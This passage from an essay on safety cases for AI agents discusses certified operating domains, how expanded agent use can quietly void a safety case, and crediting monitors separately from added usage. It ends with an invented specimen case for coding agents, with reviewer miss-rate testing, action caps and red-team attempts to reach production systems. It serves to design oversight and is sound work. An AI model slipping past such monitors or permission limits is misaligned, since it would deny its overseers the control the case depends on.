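A safety case can rely on limits to an agent's use when something enforces them. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a certified domain for each agent, based on what the agent is allowed to do as well as what it can do. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy may forbid it at certain hours. Leaving the domain invalidates the later safety guarantees and triggers a fallback to a safer state. Waymo similarly designs its taxis to reach a safe condition if they meet weather outside their limits.

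Many companies that use agents have no such mechanism. When a team doubles the work it gives its agents, the company carries on as before, perhaps without anyone noticing that the safety case has lapsed. If the case's limits do not mention volume or stakes, the expansion does not make it lapse at all. Clymer and colleagues' framework partly avoids this problem because its safety case covers everything the developer deploys, including all the copies of a model and the people who review their work. Adding a thousand agents then changes the system the case covers.

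A company may also know from experience that a better monitor will lead its staff to use agents more. If it approved the monitor on the basis of present use, it would underestimate how much agent activity the monitor will have to cover.

### Does counting it penalise good safety work?

A better monitor may lead people to use the agent more, and a safety case that counts wider use will attribute the added risk to the monitor. A team whose monitor nobody trusted would have no wider use to account for. This could discourage the work that makes agents safer.

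A company can avoid this by reporting the two effects separately. In the earlier example with 25% more work, the reviewer cut expected harm by 87%, and the extra work then raised the remaining harm by a quarter, for a net reduction of 84%. The safety team deserves credit for the 87% reduction, and the managers who assigned the extra work should be held responsible for the increase.

The net risk ratio also leaves out the benefits of wider use. If a company gets 7.9 times as much useful work done with the same expected harm, its managers could reasonably prefer that to doing the same amount of work as before more safely. But they should make that choice knowingly, and it is harder to defend if the company gets the benefits while its customers suffer the harm.

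Wider use can even reduce harm if agents replace something more dangerous. Waymo reports that its taxis have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. More taxi rides therefore prevent some injuries when they replace human-driven trips, but add a few when nobody would otherwise have made the trip. If Waymo's figures hold for the new rides, expanding the service reduces injuries as long as fewer than 82% of the added miles come from trips that nobody would otherwise have made. A company could make a similar argument for its coding agents, but it would need to know how often engineers cause similar damage when doing the same work, and how much of that work they would have done without agents.

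### A specimen

Suppose a software company uses one coding agent with an automated reviewer and accepts an expected harm of up to $20,000 a month. Its case, which expires after six months, rests on this calculation:

1.3 million actions × 1/10,000 × 15% × $1,000 = $19,500

All these numbers are invented. The table sets out what the company claims, how it checks each claim and when it has to act.

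| Claim | Measure | Trigger and response |
|---|---|---|
| All agents together take at most 1.3 million actions a month | A count that includes agents started by other agents | At 1.1 million, staff start work on a new case. At 1.3 million, the agents stop until the next month or until managers approve the new case. |
| At most one action in 10,000 is dangerous | Confirmed dangerous actions that the reviewer blocked, divided by the share it catches | Two months above the limit lead to a review. |
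| The reviewer misses at most 15% of dangerous actions | The top of the 95% range from 400 test cases each quarter, based on recent work | If the range goes above 15%, or either model changes, agents lose network access and the right to delete files until the reviewer passes again. |
| A missed dangerous action costs $1,000 on average | The cost of each incident, including those that staff discover late | One loss above $20,000, or a new kind of work, leads to a review. |
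| Agents cannot reach production systems, customer data or backups | An outside team's attempts to reach them | One success stops all agents until engineers close the route. |
| Expected harm is at most half what it was before the reviewer | The net risk ratio, including all growth in use | A ratio above 0.5 leads to a review. |

If the reviewer misses 44 of the 400 test cases, or 11%, the top of the range is just over 14%, so the reviewer passes. If it fails, the company narrows the agents' permissions instead of returning to manual approval, because tired staff might miss even more.

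If a better reviewer brought the top of the range down to 7.5%, the company could allow 2.6 million actions a month for the same expected harm, but it would first have to check that its other claims still held at that volume. Before managers approved the new case, an outside team would write what Clymer and colleagues call a risk case, which sets out how the system could fail. The people deciding between the two cases would not be those whose output depended on the agents.
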